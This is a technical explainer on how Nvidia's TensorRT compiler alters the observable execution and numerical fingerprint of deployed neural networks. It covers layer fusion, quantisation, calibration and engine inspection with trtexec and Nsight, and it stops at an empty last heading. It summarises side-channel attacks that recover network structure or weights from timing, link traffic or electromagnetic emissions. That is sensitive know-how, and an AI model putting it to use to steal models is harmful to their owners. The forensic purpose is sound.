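# How inference engines such as TensorRT change the observable fingerprint of a deployed neural network

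## What the fingerprint of a deployed network is, and who reads it

An inference engine is software that compiles a trained neural network for a particular device and runs it there. Nvidia's engine, TensorRT, runs on hardware ranging from the small Jetson boards in cameras and robots to data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The compiled network computes almost the same function as the trained one, usually much faster, but through a different sequence of operations. Its timing, its power draw and the last digits of its outputs depend on that sequence. Anyone who uses these traces to work out what a device is running, or to check a supplier's claim about it, needs to know how compilation changes them.

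### Layers and kernels

A network's definition file describes a graph. Each node is a layer, which performs one mathematical operation, and each edge is a tensor, an array of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. This description is the nominal model.

ResNet-18, a small and very common image classifier, consists mostly of residual blocks, which add a block's input back to its result. Where the data changes size inside a block, the input has to pass through a convolution of its own before the addition. The whole block then computes

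$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{BN}_2(C_2(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}_1(C_1(x))))) + \mathrm{BN}_3(C_3(x))\big)$$

Each C is a convolution, which slides small grids of weights across the data. Each BN is a batch normalisation, which after training multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The three convolutions, three batch normalisations, two ReLUs and one addition make nine nominal operations. In the first block of this type, with standard 224 × 224 images, C₁ takes about 58 million multiplications, C₂ about 116 million, and C₃, on the shortcut, about 6 million.

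A GPU runs a neural network as a series of kernels rather than as layers. A kernel is a program that thousands of threads execute at once on different parts of the data. The CPU launches a kernel by putting it, its arguments and the number of threads on a queue, which Nvidia's programming platform CUDA calls a stream. The GPU works through the queue in order.

In its default mode, a framework such as PyTorch runs a model one operation at a time. For each operation it calls a library routine, which launches one or more kernels. The example block therefore produces at least nine launches, and a convolution routine sometimes adds a helper kernel that rearranges data. Kernels write their intermediate results to the GPU's memory, and later kernels read them back. The record of launches closely matches the nominal model's sequence of operations, and attacks that infer a network's layers from a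 time-ordered trace rely on that match.

### Building and running an engine

TensorRT has a build phase, which developers usually carry out beforehand, and a run phase, which does not go through the model's code.

According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, the developer starts a build by supplying a network definition, usually a file in the ONNX exchange format, and a configuration that sets options such as memory limits and allowed kernels. The developer also marks which tensors are outputs, and the builder may optimise away any other tensor. The example block is in the middle of its network, so any of its nine intermediate results may be missing from the compiled version.

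Shafi, Rai and colleagues, in *Demystifying TensorRT*, tested the software on two Jetson boards and drew up the order of the passes. With their two kinds of fusion taken together, it runs:

1. Removal of unused layers: the builder deletes layers that contribute nothing to any output.
2. Fusion: the builder replaces several layers, in a chain or on parallel branches, with one that a single kernel can compute.
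3. Precision: layers move from 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) to shorter formats such as FP16 or INT8, with calibration on sample data where INT8 requires it.
4. Kernel selection: the builder times candidate kernels, which TensorRT calls tactics, on the target GPU and picks a fast combination.

That order describes an older release, and the precision pass has since changed. According to NVIDIA, networks have been strongly typed by default since TensorRT 11.0, which means the number formats in the network definition determine the precision. The old per-layer settings and the INT8 calibrator have been removed. Investigators will still encounter the old behaviour, because NVIDIA was telling Jetson users to stay on version 10 as late as release 11.3, and a device in the field may not have been updated for years.

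Kernels differ in the data layout they expect, and converting between layouts takes time, so the builder minimises the combined running time of the kernels and conversions rather than choosing the fastest kernel for each layer separately. A compiled network can therefore contain conversion steps that are absent from the nominal model.

The build produces an engine, which developers can save to disk as a plan file. In the run phase, an application loads the plan, fills the input buffers and makes one call that queues the required kernels on a CUDA stream. The executed structure consists of those kernels and their order, sizes and number formats.

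### A definition

The engine is a function of five things:

$$E = \mathrm{build}(M, p, d, v, \varepsilon)$$

M is the nominal model, p the precision and other build settings, d the device, v the software version and ε the timing noise during the build. The fingerprint is what one observer's measurement of that engine yields:

$$F = \mathrm{measure}(E, x)$$

where x stands for the inputs that the engine processes meanwhile. A different observer makes a different measurement and gets a different F from the same engine.

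Each of the five arguments matters. The device can affect the engine's size. From a 44.65-megabyte ResNet-18 file, Shafi and colleagues built an engine of 22.5 megabytes for the smaller Xavier NX board and one of 52.49 megabytes for the larger Xavier AGX, although both boards have GPUs of the same architecture. The software version matters because, by default, an engine loads only under the TensorRT version that built it, so an upgrade normally means a rebuild. Batch size, one of the build settings, can change the choice of kernels.

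Because of the noise term, the same build inputs can produce different engines, so a rebuild may change the network's outputs. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* attributes the noise to other work on the GPU and fluctuations in its clock speed, either of which can change which of two similarly fast kernels TensorRT selects. Shafi and colleagues built ResNet-18 three times from the same weights on the same AGX board. Out of 60,000 predictions, any two of the three engines disagreed on between 183 and 243. On the NX board, two of the three engines agreed on every prediction, and the third differed from both on 105.

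This source of variation ends once the engine is built. NVIDIA states that a finished engine gives the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, except in networks that use certain random-fill or scatter operations. Moving an input to a different slot in a batch, or changing the other inputs in the batch, can still alter its result. A fingerprint therefore belongs to a particular build, so one model can have many fingerprints. An observer who measures only coarsely may also get the same result from many different models.

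Measurements of an engine yield two kinds of fingerprint. An execution fingerprint is the pattern that running the network leaves in timing, memory traffic, power, emissions or profiler records. A numerical fingerprint consists of small, repeatable differences in the outputs caused by rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ slightly, and different kernels add numbers in different orders.

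*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an easily checked example. Squaring every entry of a 100 × 100 matrix filled with 0.01 and adding up the squares should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two GPUs use different matrix multiplication kernels, which group the sum differently. The A100's answer is off by one step of the FP32 format and the H100's by sixteen. Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model is in practice a family of nearly identical functions, one for each type of hardware. TensorRT enlarges the family because its builder can pick different kernels for the same hardware.

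A fingerprint differs from a watermark, which an owner puts into a model or its outputs on purpose, knowing in advance what to look for. Nobody designs a fingerprint, so whoever wants to recognise one must first collect examples, generally by building and measuring reference engines. Relying on just one build of each engine is unsafe because of the noise term.

### The observers

**A program sharing the hardware** cannot list another program's kernels, but it can measure its own delays. *InferNet* (2023) describes an earlier attack, Leaky DNN, that used the delays caused by switching the GPU between programs to infer a network's layers during training. *InferNet* calls such time-ordered traces fragile, because system noise or randomised scheduling can spoil them, and uses aggregate profiles of GPU activity instead. The spying program can also run on a different GPU from its victim. In *NVBleed*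 (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues placed the two on separate GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. They could distinguish 18 applications, including deep learning models, with 97.8% accuracy from the traffic on the link. Their machines used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are now old. A driver patch can block access to the traffic counters, but the spy can still time its own transfers. *CloakLM* (2026) rates timing attacks over shared links as weak because they reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. Those properties could still be enough to identify which network is running, though they are of little use for stealing its weights.

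**A person with a probe** near the device records electromagnetic emissions or power draw. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered parameters of convolutional networks from Jetson boards this way. A convolution adds up partial sums, and each partial sum leaks one or a few of the weights. A probe can also reveal structure. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) summarises an attack on a reprogrammable Xilinx chip in which convolutions appeared in the trace as repetitive patterns and ReLUs as sharp spikes. Counting layers from the repetitions works for simple models but is harder on parallel hardware. It also assumes that each nominal layer has its own stretch of the trace, and fusion can break that assumption.

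**A customer** sees only outputs, and therefore only the numerical fingerprint, plus response times, which are less informative over a network. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) proposed identifying the hardware from deviations in a classifier's confidence values, or from labels alone by choosing inputs near a decision boundary. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the same effect can change a language model's text. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues ran the same model on three systems and asked it a yes-or-no question about the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on an A100 running the serving software SGLang, 0.50 on an H100 running SGLang and 0.56 on an H100 running TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's version of TensorRT for language models. The last was high enough to change the printed answer. A customer who wants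 to use this method must already know the model and assemble a working copy of every candidate system for comparison. Wimbauer and colleagues needed 30, and they consider the method infeasible against proprietary services whose systems outsiders cannot reproduce.

**Someone holding the engine file** has by far the most evidence. The file, called a plan, contains the compiled model graph, the chosen tactics and, unless the developer stripped them out, nearly all the weights. With a matching GPU and TensorRT version, the holder can also profile the engine and list its kernel launches. NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted native code, and the format has no sandbox, so it is safer for investigators to load a suspect plan on an isolated machine.

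**The operator's own monitor** usually records much less than the operator could collect. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters that can be read from Nvidia GPUs without slowing them: utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the host, each read once a second. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports a ten-second interval on the supercomputer Perlmutter, where the log also includes the activity of the separate FP32, FP64 and tensor units, which gives some hint of numerical precision. These rates are too slow to show individual layers. Shafi and colleagues' ResNet-18 engine processed 227 images a second on the smaller Jetson board, so one reading a second would average over more than two hundred passes through the network. Profiling each kernel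 would show far more, but Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300%.

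## Finding out which layers were fused

Fusion reduces the number of kernels a device launches. TensorRT applies it automatically wherever the network's graph matches a supported pattern. The rules are public, so anyone who has the nominal model can predict most of the engine's layers and check the prediction with NVIDIA's tools.

### The rules and what prevents them

NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* covers more than twenty patterns, and the table gives the ones most relevant to image networks. A pointwise operation computes each output value from the input values at the same position. Broadcasting repeats a smaller tensor to match the shape of a larger one. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately.

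| Nominal layers | Replacement | What prevents the fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, then a scale (uniform or per channel) | One convolution with new weights | The scale raises values to a power that is not constant |
| Convolution, then ReLU or Clip | One convolution | Nothing listed |
| Convolution, then GELU | One convolution | Input and output are not both FP16 or both INT8, or the GPU is older than the Turing generation |
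| Convolution, then a sum, minimum or maximum with another tensor | One convolution | A sum broadcasts along any dimension except the batch |
| Neighbouring pointwise operations | One pointwise layer | A constant holds more than one value, a scale differs by channel, or the chain is too long |
| Convolution, then pooling | One layer | The two layers have different precisions |
| Padding, then convolution | One convolution | Any padding size is negative |
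| Depthwise convolution, then convolution, each with an activation | One layer | Either convolution is not INT8, or the GPU's compute capability (Nvidia's version number for GPU features) is below 7.2 |

A fusion can also fail because the engine has to keep a tensor that the fusion would remove. This happens when the developer marks a convolution's raw result as an output, or when a second layer reads it. Several of the conditions for fusion concern number formats, so changing the precision can also change the list of layers.

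### Folding a scale into a convolution

The fixed numbers in a batch normalisation come from a mean μ and a variance σ² recorded during training, and from a learned scale γ and shift β. For a convolution result z, the normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}}+\beta$$

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Let s = γ/√(σ² + δ), and write the convolution as z = W∗x + b. Substitution gives

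$$\mathrm{BN}(W*x+b) = (sW)*x + \big(s(b-\mu)+\beta\big)$$

This is another convolution, with weights W′ = sW and bias b′ = s(b − μ) + β. The builder computes the new weights once, so the device never performs the normalisation.

For example, suppose an output channel has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and no bias. If μ = 0.1, √(σ² + δ) = 0.5, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.2, then s = 3. The folded weights are 1.5 and −0.6, and the folded bias is 3 × (0 − 0.1) + 0.2 = −0.1. For the input (2, 1), the original convolution gives 0.8, which the normalisation turns into 3 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.3. The folded convolution gives 3 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.3 directly.

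Anyone who extracts weights from an engine will find W′ and b′, which do not match the weights in the original training file. They can be compared only if the original weights are folded in the same way. The original values cannot be recovered from W′ and b′, because infinitely many combinations of W, γ, μ, σ² and β produce the same result. Folding also moves the rounding to a different place in the calculation, so the last digits of the output can change.

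Whether the builder can fold a normalisation into a convolution depends on the order of the layers. DenseNet, another image classifier, puts some of its normalisations before a ReLU and a convolution rather than after a convolution. The builder cannot move these past the ReLU into the next convolution's weights, so it can at best combine them with the ReLU. In other networks, the normalisation may be gone before TensorRT loads the model, since some export tools fold it while writing the ONNX file.

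### Activations, additions and pointwise chains

A convolution kernel holds each finished sum in a register, the GPU's fastest storage, before writing it to memory. Applying ReLU then, by replacing a negative sum with zero, adds very little work, whereas a separate ReLU kernel would have to read the whole tensor back from memory and write it out again. Fused addition works similarly: the kernel reads the matching value from the other branch, adds it to the sum and writes only the total.

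TensorRT fuses chains of pointwise operations in two stages. For example, SiLU, an activation common in object detectors, multiplies a value by its sigmoid, and an ONNX file usually represents it as two operations. The builder first joins them into one pointwise layer. If that layer has one input and one output, TensorRT treats it as a generic activation and can then fuse it into a preceding convolution.

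Some longer patterns have dedicated replacements. The activation GELU is

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=0.5x\left(1+\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)$$

An ONNX file may represent the GELU activation as a division, an error function, an addition and two multiplications. TensorRT fuses these into one operation. It also fuses several calculations that include a sum over many values, such as the L2 norm, which squares the values, sums them and takes the square root.

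Two ordinary convolutions in a row generally stay separate. Each output value of the second depends on a neighbourhood of values from the first, across all channels, and different groups of GPU threads compute those values. A fused kernel would have to coordinate those groups or repeat much of the work.

### Parallel branches and attention

TensorRT can also merge layers that run in parallel. According to Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, in *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, it combines layers that have the same input and filter size into one kernel. In GoogLeNet, for example, three of the four branches in each module begin with a 1 × 1 convolution of the same input. The rule does not apply to C₁ and C₃ in the ResNet-18 block with a convolution on its shortcut. They share an input, but C₁ has 3 × 3 filters and C₃ has 1 × 1 filters.

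Transformers offer more opportunities for merging. Their attention layers multiply one input by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarking* includes a May 2026 record of a large vision transformer where TensorRT combined these three products into one layer with a 3 × 1,024 × 1,024 block of weights. NVIDIA adds new merges over time. In release 11.1, it added one for two matrix products in the feed-forward part of language models, but only in a 4-bit format on its DGX Spark computer.

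Attention is calculated as softmax(QKᵀ)V, usually with a mask that excludes some positions. Without fusion, this takes a matrix product, a softmax and a second matrix product, with a large table of scores stored between steps. The vision transformer has 16 attention heads and divides each image into 197 positions, so a batch of 128 images produces 128 × 16 × 197 × 197 scores per layer, or about 79 million, which take up 159 megabytes in FP16. A fused kernel works through the scores in small pieces and never stores the whole table. Fused attention is the main exception to the rule that large matrix products keep their own kernels.

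NVIDIA's *Fused Attention* lists the conditions for fusing attention, which differ by GPU. In FP16, the size of each head must be a multiple of 8. The maximum is 256 on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but 128 on data-centre Blackwell GPUs such as the B200. A model with heads of size 256 can therefore have fused attention on an H100 but separate kernels on the newer B200.

Whether attention is fused also depends on how the developer wrote it. TensorRT has a dedicated attention operator, and if no fused kernel fits, the build stops with an error unless the developer has allowed TensorRT to split the operator into smaller steps. If the developer instead wrote attention as separate matrix products and a softmax, the builder may leave them unfused if it estimates that fusing them would not be faster, and the build still succeeds.

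### The residual block as three kernels

Applied to the example block from ResNet-18, the rules reduce nine nominal operations to three kernels. Folding removes the three batch normalisations, which leaves three convolutions, two ReLUs and an addition. C₁ absorbs the first ReLU. Of the two convolutions that feed the addition, whichever runs last can absorb both the addition and the final ReLU. The likely result is:

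1. C₁ with BN₁ folded in, followed by ReLU.
2. C₂ with BN₂ folded in.
3. C₃ with BN₃ folded in, followed by the addition and ReLU.

C₃ could also run earlier, in which case C₂ would absorb the addition. Shafi and colleagues report a layer named `res2a_branch1 + res2a + res2a_relu`, which matches the order in the list. In the usual ResNet naming scheme, `res2a_branch1` is the convolution on the shortcut, `res2a` is the addition and `res2a_relu` is the ReLU after it. The shortcut convolution absorbed the addition, so it had to run after the main branch. The name contains no batch normalisation, although ResNets have one after every convolution, so either the builder or an earlier tool had folded it into the weights.

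In the first stage of ResNet-18, a tensor has 64 channels of 56 × 56 values, or 200,704 numbers, so each write or read that fusion avoids there saves about 0.4 megabytes of memory traffic in FP16. The example block, which starts the second stage, doubles the number of channels and halves the height and width, so its intermediate tensors have 128 channels of 28 × 28 values, about 0.2 megabytes each. Nine separate operations produce eight intermediate tensors and three fused kernels produce two, so fusion saves six writes and six reads, about 2.4 megabytes per image. Moving that much data would take about 18 microseconds at the 137 gigabytes per second that Shafi and colleagues list for the Jetson Xavier AGX.

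An observer of memory traffic may not see the full difference. GPUs cache recently used data, and a tensor that stays in the cache may never reach main memory, whether or not the layers were fused. The AGX's 512-kilobyte second-level cache can hold only two of the block's tensors. Data-centre GPUs have caches of tens of megabytes, so fusion could save much less main-memory traffic on them.

Fusion also removes six kernel launches from the block. NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* reports that each launch takes roughly 5 to 15 microseconds of CPU time, so six take 30 to 90. On a small network, the GPU often finishes a kernel before the CPU has queued the next one. These waits appear as gaps in a trace, and fusion removes some of them.

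After fusion, a trace of this block has no separate activations, normalisations or additions, which hinders attacks that rely on spotting them. Each convolution still has its own kernel and does the same number of multiplications as before. C₂ still runs after C₁ because it uses C₁'s output, so only the position of C₃ is uncertain.

### Different models with the same compiled layers

Because many patterns lead to the same replacement, two different network definitions can end up identical. Consider these two endings for an image classifier:

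| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Convolution with built-in padding | Padding |
| Batch normalisation | Convolution without padding |
| ReLU | Scale that multiplies by 1 and adds 0 |
| Global average pooling | ReLU |
| | ReLU |
| | Mean over height and width, keeping both dimensions |

Under NVIDIA's rules, the builder can fold Model A's batch normalisation into its convolution. In Model B, it can absorb the padding into the convolution, remove the scale, merge the two ReLUs and replace the mean with a pooling layer. Both models then become a convolution with ReLU followed by average pooling, and their weights are the same if Model B's convolution started with the weights and bias that Model A's has after folding. Timing noise during the build might lead to different kernels for the two models, but it could also do so for two builds of Model A.

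No measurement of the running engine can then establish whether the original had four layers or six, though the names stored in the engine might, if the developer left them in. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the device's output, since both models compute the same function, but it is a problem for anyone who offers a reconstructed layer list as proof that a device runs a particular model file.

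Conversely, two models with identical outputs can have clearly different timing. Language models use a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones and makes about half of the attention scores unnecessary. NVIDIA says that TensorRT can skip the unnecessary half, for up to twice the speed, but only if the network definition builds the mask in a form that the optimiser recognises. A definition that loads the same mask as a stored table of numbers would not get this speedup.

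### Inspecting an engine

An investigator who has the nominal model should start by writing down the expected fused layers. The check then has four steps.

**1. Read the build log.** The builder reports its optimisation steps as messages at the information level. The application that runs the build has to pass them on, and Nvidia's command-line tool `trtexec` can print them. The following command builds an engine with verbose logging and saves a detailed list of its layers:

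```
trtexec --onnx=model.onnx --verbose --skipInference \
  --profilingVerbosity=detailed \
  --exportLayerInfo=layers.json --saveEngine=model.plan
```

**2. Reading the layer list.** Each entry in `layers.json` is one layer of the finished engine, with its inputs, outputs, number formats and tactic. NVIDIA's free TensorRT Engine Explorer can load the file as a table with one row per layer.

**3. Inspecting the deployed engine.** A fresh build may differ from the engine on the device. The engine inspector, a programming interface that `trtexec` also uses, reads the same layer information from an existing plan file. If the plan's origin is unknown, it is sensible to run `trtexec` with `--getPlanVersionOnly` first, because this prints the TensorRT version without loading the engine. It works on plans from version 8.6 onwards.

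**4. Confirm with a profiler.** Nsight Systems, Nvidia's system-wide profiler, records the kernels that the GPU really runs:

```
nsys profile --cuda-graph-trace=node \
  --capture-range cudaProfilerApi -o run \
  trtexec --loadEngine=model.plan \
  --iterations=20 --warmUp=0 --duration=0
```

Profiling a saved engine rather than the build is important because a recording of the build would include all the rejected candidate kernels.

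The inspector can show only what the developer chose to store. NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* describes three settings, fixed at build time: detailed information, layer names only (the default) and nothing. With the last setting, the investigator has to work from kernel names and durations, preferably comparing them with those of reference engines built from the suspected model.

### Reading fused names

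In the simplest case, a fused layer's name joins the original names with a plus sign, so a matrix multiplication `ip1` and an activation `relu1` become `ip1 + relu1`. Fused pointwise operations have names such as `fusedPointwiseNode(add1, relu1)`. You can decode both kinds of name by looking up each part in the ONNX file, which a graph viewer such as Netron can display.

Searching for plus signs is not enough with current engines. One of NVIDIA's examples is a layer called `__mye15868_conv_act_pool_myl0_2`. Its type, `conv_act_pool`, shows that it combines a convolution, an activation and a pooling step. Its dimensions fit the start of a ResNet, with a 224 × 224 colour image as input, 64 filters of 7 × 7 as weights, and 64 channels of 56 × 56 as output. The original node names are in a separate metadata field, which for this layer lists seven ONNX nodes, including four that convert between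 number formats.

The metadata is even more useful for transformers. In the vision transformer, NVIDIA's record lists 16 ONNX nodes for the merged query, key and value layer and nine for the next layer, the fused attention layer `_gemm_mha_v2_myl0_153`. The letters `mha` stand for multi-head attention, and finding them in the layer list is the quickest way to confirm that attention has fused. However, the metadata field can be empty, as in NVIDIA's example of an engine compiled directly from PyTorch.

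Kernel names require more caution. Many convolution kernels have `relu` in their names because they can apply a ReLU, but frameworks such as PyTorch also use them for plain convolutions. It is better evidence of fusion if no separate activation kernel runs after the convolution.

### What each tool misses

| Tool | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build log | Optimisation steps during the build | Nothing is available to someone who has only the plan file |
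| Engine inspector | Final layers and, at the detailed setting, shapes, formats, tactics and ONNX nodes | The kernels that each layer launches; actual dimensions, if the engine accepts inputs of varying size |
| TensorRT's built-in profiler | Time per engine layer | Separate times for layers inside a loop and in some transformer subgraphs |
| Nsight Deep Learning Designer | Time per engine layer, linked to ONNX nodes | Requires the ONNX model |
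| Nsight Systems | Every kernel and memory copy, in order | Links to layers, if the developer turned off the engine's markers |

The markers in the last row are labels that TensorRT places around each layer while it runs, so that a profiler can match kernels to layers. A single layer may launch several kernels. Nsight Systems also shows the data layout conversions that TensorRT adds between layers, which are easy to mistake for layers of the network. Detailed markers slow down the queuing of work, so it is better to measure timing on an engine with the default setting.

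In TensorRT 10, the inspector also did not show the layers inside some subgraphs handled by a newer optimiser, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Inspector*. A short layer list from such an engine is therefore weak evidence of heavy fusion. Scripts written for version 10 may fail on version 11. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating IEngineInspector Usage from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, the new output splits the combined format and data-type field in two and replaces the list of input and output names with structured entries.

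TensorRT lets developers mark a tensor to inspect its values, but NVIDIA warns that this can disable fusions that would have removed the tensor. The debug engine then has more layers than the deployed one. Another option marks only tensors that survive fusion and does not affect optimisation. This shows directly which intermediate results still exist, although it cannot mark all of them and its tensor names do not match the inspector's.

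### CUDA graphs and auxiliary streams

Two features can make the same fused layers look different in a trace. The first is the CUDA graph, a recording of a sequence of kernels that the CPU can launch as one object. An application records the graph by running the engine once, then replays it for each new input. The GPU executes the same kernels, but the CPU no longer launches them individually and the gaps between them shrink. An observer who counts launch calls on the CPU would see one call for the whole network.

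The effect of CUDA graphs on total time depends on how busy the GPU is. For the vision transformer with batches of 128 images, NVIDIA measured an average of 54.11 milliseconds without CUDA graphs and 53.90 with them. A small network that processes one image at a time has much less computation to overlap with kernel launches, so CUDA graphs can speed it up far more.

According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT 11.0.0 Release Notes*, `trtexec` now uses CUDA graphs by default. Traces from versions 10 and 11 may therefore have different gaps even if the layers are the same. The option `--cuda-graph-trace=node` in the profiling command makes Nsight Systems list the kernels inside a graph individually, and `--noCudaGraph` turns graphs off in `trtexec`. Engines cannot use graphs if the network has loops, conditional branches or tensor sizes that depend on the data, because recording fails.

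Auxiliary streams are extra queues that let independent layers run at the same time. The developer sets a maximum number before the build, and TensorRT may use fewer. In the residual block, the shortcut convolution C₃ needs only the block's input, so it could run alongside C₁ if C₂ absorbs the addition. In the engine that Shafi and colleagues describe, C₃ absorbed the addition and had to run last, so it could not overlap with C₁.

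When two kernels overlap, their order in a trace can vary from run to run, and each may take longer because they share the GPU. The detailed layer list includes a stream number for every layer, which helps separate the overlapping kernels. NVIDIA also describes servers that process several requests at once on separate streams. Their traces mix kernels from different passes through the network, and an investigator has to sort these by stream before comparing them with the predicted layers.

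## Finding out which precision each layer runs in

The same fused convolution can run in FP32, FP16, INT8 or one of several newer 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and each format has its own kernels. The format affects the engine's size, memory traffic, speed and the last digits of its outputs. Up to TensorRT 10, the builder could choose the format for each layer. Since version 11, the model file determines it, so an investigator needs to know which version built the engine.

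### How quantisation works

Converting a network from FP32 to FP16 mostly means keeping fewer digits. INT8 can hold only the whole numbers from −128 to 127, so the software first divides each real value by a scale. In NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, the formulas for quantising a value x with a scale s, and for converting it back, are

$$x_q=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{x}{s},-128,127\right)\right),\qquad \hat{x}=s\,x_q$$

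Clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Rounding moves each value to the nearest whole number, or to the even one if two are equally near.

The folded convolution in the batch normalisation example had weights 1.5 and −0.6 and a bias of −0.1, and it returned 2.3 for the input (2, 1). In INT8, the weight scale is the largest weight divided by 127, which is 1.5/127, or about 0.0118. The weights become 127 and −51. With an input scale of 0.02, the inputs become 100 and 50. The kernel multiplies and adds these whole numbers to get 127 × 100 − 51 × 50 = 10,150. It then multiplies the total by both scales, which gives 2.398. Adding the bias gives 2.298 instead of 2.3.

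Integer addition is exact, so INT8 kernels that add the same products in different orders get the same total. This removes one source of the numerical fingerprint, but the floating-point steps around the sum, such as multiplying by the scales, can still round differently.

The table lists the quantised formats in TensorRT 11. Activations here are the values that pass between layers, not functions such as ReLU.

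| Format | Range | Values that share a scale | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −128 to 127 | A whole tensor or, for weights, one channel | Weights and activations |
| FP8 | −448 to 448 | A whole tensor or, for weights, one channel | Weights and activations |
| MXFP8 | −448 to 448 | A block of 32 | Weights and activations |
| INT4 | −8 to 7 | A block of 64 or 128 | Weights only |
| NVFP4 | −6 to 6 | A block of 16 | Weights and activations |

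INT8 values are evenly spaced, while FP8 values are closer together near zero. FP8 values are 1/8 apart between 1 and 2, but 32 apart between 256 and 448. The device computes a new scale for each block of MXFP8 or NVFP4 activations while the network runs. In the other formats, activation scales are fixed before deployment and have to come from sample data.

### Calibration

NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* describes how older versions of TensorRT found INT8 scales during the build:

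1. The builder makes an FP32 engine, runs it on the sample data and records a histogram of the values in each tensor.
2. It derives a scale from each histogram and writes the scales into a calibration table.
3. It builds the INT8 engine from the table and the network definition.

NVIDIA found that about 500 images were enough for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

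The second step involves a trade-off, because a smaller scale rounds more finely but clips the largest values. Suppose nearly all of a tensor's values are below 2.54, but one sample reaches 12.7. A min-max calibrator uses the largest value and sets the scale to 12.7/127 = 0.1. An entropy calibrator is designed to preserve as much information about the distribution as possible, which usually means clipping outliers. If it cuts off the range at 2.54, the scale is 0.02. The value 1.234 then becomes 1.24 instead of 1.2, but 12.7 becomes 2.54. NVIDIA recommended entropy calibration for convolutional networks and min-max calibration for language models such as BERT.

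Different sample data can change the scales, and therefore the outputs, even if the weights and the calibration method stay the same. In the convolution example, an input scale of 0.02 corresponds to a largest sample value of 2.54. If another set of samples reached 3.81, min-max calibration would give a scale of 0.03. The inputs (2, 1) would become 67 and 33, and the output would be 2.319 instead of 2.298. Even small changes can alter the predicted label. When Shafi and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 engines that gave different labels to the same images, the class probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007. Those were FP16 engines, so calibration didn't cause the differences, but a change of that size from any cause could also alter a label.

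The order of the samples can affect the scales that an entropy calibrator produces. If a batch contains a value beyond the end of the histogram, the builder widens the histogram by a power of two. If this happens in the last batch, about half of the bins may be nearly empty, which can produce a poor scale. NVIDIA guaranteed identical scales only for the same samples in the same order, with the same batch size and device. Reproducing an old INT8 engine therefore requires the calibration table or the complete calibration set-up. Developers could reuse tables from NVIDIA's recommended calibrators on other devices, but generally not with other TensorRT releases.

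### What changed in TensorRT 11

In TensorRT 10, setting an FP16 or INT8 flag allowed the builder to use that precision but did not require it. According to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, the builder still used a higher-precision kernel if it was faster or if no low-precision one existed. Developers could request a precision for a single layer, but by default the builder overrode the request if another kernel was faster. The builder also kept some layers near the output in FP32 to reduce quantisation noise. NVIDIA calls this approach implicit quantisation when it involves INT8, because the model file does not specify where INT8 applies.

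Two candidate kernels for a layer could run in different precisions, so timing noise could change the layer's precision from one build to the next. An engine built with the INT8 flag might run some layers in INT8, some in FP16 and some in FP32, and the original model file would not show which precision each layer uses.

The *TensorRT 10.12.0 Release Notes* list many of the precision controls as deprecated, and NVIDIA removed them in 11.0 along with the calibrators. Developers now have to set precision in the model before the build, using tensor types, cast operations and Q/DQ nodes. A Q node quantises a tensor and a DQ node converts it back, each using a scale stored in the model file. Version 10 supported both this method, called explicit quantisation, and the older controls and calibrators, so a version 10 engine may have been built with either.

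NVIDIA's *Migrating from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* recommends a separate tool, ModelOpt, for preparing the file. The first of these commands converts an FP32 model to use FP16, and the second calibrates a model and inserts Q/DQ nodes:

```
python -m modelopt.onnx.autocast --onnx_path resnet18.onnx

python -m modelopt.onnx.quantization --onnx_path resnet18.onnx \
  --calibration_data samples.npz --output_path resnet18_qdq.onnx
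```

In the formula E = build(M, p, d, v, ε), precision has moved from the build settings p to the model M. The timing noise ε can still change the kernels but no longer the tensor types. Two companies that quantise the same trained network with different sample data now produce two different ONNX files, whose scales can be inspected. The trained FP32 file doesn't contain the scales, so it is not enough to build a matching reference engine.

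Engines can differ even when their types are fixed. Shafi and colleagues also built ResNet-18 three times in FP32 on the Jetson AGX, and pairs of engines differed on 95 to 151 predictions, compared with 183 to 243 for their FP16 engines.

NVIDIA did not extend the new rule to the Jetson AGX Orin's deep learning accelerator (DLA) until release 11.4.1. The DLA is a separate processor that can run parts of a network instead of the GPU.

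### Where the file and the arithmetic still differ

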